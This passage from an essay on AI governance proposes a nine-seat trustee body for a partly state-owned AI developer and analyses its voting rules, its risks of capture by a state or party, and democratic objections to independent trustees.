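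Statutes are still needed because only a legislature can waive a government's immunity from suit or give outsiders a general right to enforce a trust. A statute can also cover every developer. Law professors Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI startups' boards to have a safety committee. That would partly answer Fried and Reiter, who expect trustees at one or two companies to do society little good because rivals without trustees will take up any profitable project the trustees reject.

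### A nine-seat trustee body

Suppose a state owns 51% of an AI developer and private investors own 49%. Nine trustees elect a majority of the board. Private stockholders effectively elect the other directors, because the state's shares vote in the same proportions as theirs. The trustees serve single six-year terms, and three seats become vacant every two years:

| Vacancy round | Seats and who fills them |
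|---|---|
| A | Head of government; national academy of sciences; employees |
| B | Governing parties in the legislature; largest opposition party; private stockholders |
| C | Highest court; private stockholders; employees |

Electing or dismissing a director takes five votes, however many trustees are in office, so nobody can gain control by leaving seats empty. A requirement of six would let any four trustees block every election. When a term ends, the trustee stays until a successor arrives, for up to six months. If the appointing body has not acted by then, the other eight trustees fill the seat with at least six votes.

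Only a court can remove a single trustee, and only for cause. Two of three groups can dismiss all nine without giving a reason:

- the state, by a majority vote of the legislature
- private stockholders, by two-thirds of all shares with no link to the state
- employees, by a majority in a secret ballot

The same bodies then appoint new trustees for the rest of each term. From the day someone calls the vote until the result, the sitting trustees cannot replace directors or consent to the transfer of a model. All three groups must agree to end the trustee body or change these rules.

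#### A state with 51%

Under an ordinary 75% override that counts all shares, this state could block any attempt to dismiss the trustees, and it could dismiss them itself with only 49% of the other votes. In the nine-seat design, it could do either only with the support of private shareholders who own about a third of the whole company, or of most of the employees.

The state could try to regain its veto by selling shares to friendly buyers. If it sold a little over 24.5% of the company and those shares counted as private, the buyers would hold more than a third of the private votes and could stop private stockholders from reaching two-thirds. If the legislature also refused its support, employees would be the only group left, and they could not act alone. The state would keep about 26.5% of the company and could fully protect trustees it liked.

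To prevent this, shares the state has sold should not count in the private group for several years, whoever owns them. This rule is crude because it also excludes buyers with no ties to the government. But it is easier to apply than a test of whether a buyer is friendly with the government, which a court would have to decide from private conversations.

#### One party with several appointing bodies

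A party that wins the presidency and the legislature appoints two trustees. If it also controls the highest court and the academy, it appoints four, which is still one vote short of electing directors. Appointing all four takes at least four years because the vacancies are staggered, unless trustees die or resign early, and in many countries the party would have to win another election by then.

The opposition's seat is the weak point, because some ruling parties tolerate or sponsor a tame opposition, which would then supply the fifth trustee. The legislature could also change how the academy or the court makes decisions without changing the trust itself. The trust agreement could transfer that body's seat to another after such a change, but a judge, possibly from the same court, would have to decide whether the body had lost its independence.

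Dismissing all nine trustees also removes the protection of staggered terms. A party that controls four appointing bodies could then fill four seats at once instead of waiting four years. It already controls the legislature's vote, so it would need only the employees or the private stockholders to agree to the dismissal. Filling the vacancies in three stages would make dismissal less tempting, but it would leave the developer with an incomplete trustee body for up to four years.

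#### Trustees who abuse their power

If five trustees appointed directors who gave contracts to the trustees' own firms, any of the other four could go to court. The outside enforcer could do so even if all nine were involved. Self-dealing is difficult to prove, but judges know how to handle such cases.

Suppose instead that the five trustees honestly but stubbornly blocked every military use of the company's models, including defensive uses that most voters wanted. They would have broken no rule, so only a dismissal vote could remove them. The legislature could dismiss them in a few weeks if either investors or employees agreed. But investors and employees could together use the same power to dismiss trustees who had been right to delay a dangerous model.

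Some abuses might benefit all three groups, leaving none of them with a reason to act. For example, a surveillance system could help the government, raise the share price and secure jobs. The outside enforcer could sue if the system clearly violated the developer's purpose, but courts have little experience deciding what benefits humanity.

### The democratic objection

An elected government may have a better claim to control a publicly owned developer than any trustee. Voters can remove a government, and their taxes paid for the shares. Trustees who choose their own successors are what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". If a charter takes away the state's votes, the public has less say than any other owner, even though it holds the most shares.

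Popular AI similarly complains that buying Anthropic shares or paying for a subscription leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable use largely with the same small group. Replacing founders with trustees does not by itself give the public the say that Wilkins and Tucker want for it.

Expertise also doesn't fully justify leaving decisions to trustees. Estimating whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes technical knowledge. But people don't need that knowledge to have a legitimate view on whether the police should use AI to identify protesters, or how many job losses are acceptable in return for cheaper medicine. Trustees have no better claim to decide those questions than other citizens do.

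Defenders of independent trustees can reply that a government's claim to control the developer depends on voters being able to remove that government. A head of government with sole control of a leading AI developer could use its models to watch opponents, influence voters or break into rivals' computers, which could weaken the elections that justified that control. Democracies already withhold some powers from each office for similar reasons. For example, ministers do not normally decide trials or count the votes in their own elections.

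This reply is a strong argument against giving control to one minister or president. It also supports dividing control among several public bodies, but it is not a reason to let trustees pick their own successors. It is compatible with giving the final word to a broad legislative majority that includes much of the opposition.

Many governments let central banks set interest rates independently, but a legislature can still give a central bank an inflation target and see whether it misses. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI developer has benefited humanity, so voters would find it much harder to tell whether its independent trustees were doing their job.

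People who accept divided control could still dispute the seats for employees and private stockholders. These groups hold four seats in the nine-seat example, yet neither answers to the public, and both may profit from faster development. Giving their seats to the legislature would make the body more democratic but also easier for one party to capture. Citizens chosen by lot would belong to no party but would depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

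A government at war might need a model within hours, before nine trustees could meet. A short emergency power to act without the trustees, which expired unless the legislature renewed it, would meet that need. Critics can point out that governments often renew such powers and that a model is hard to take back once it has been handed over.

A government also answers only to the voters of one country, while Anthropic states its purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity. AI affects people in other countries too, and they have no seat among the nine trustees.
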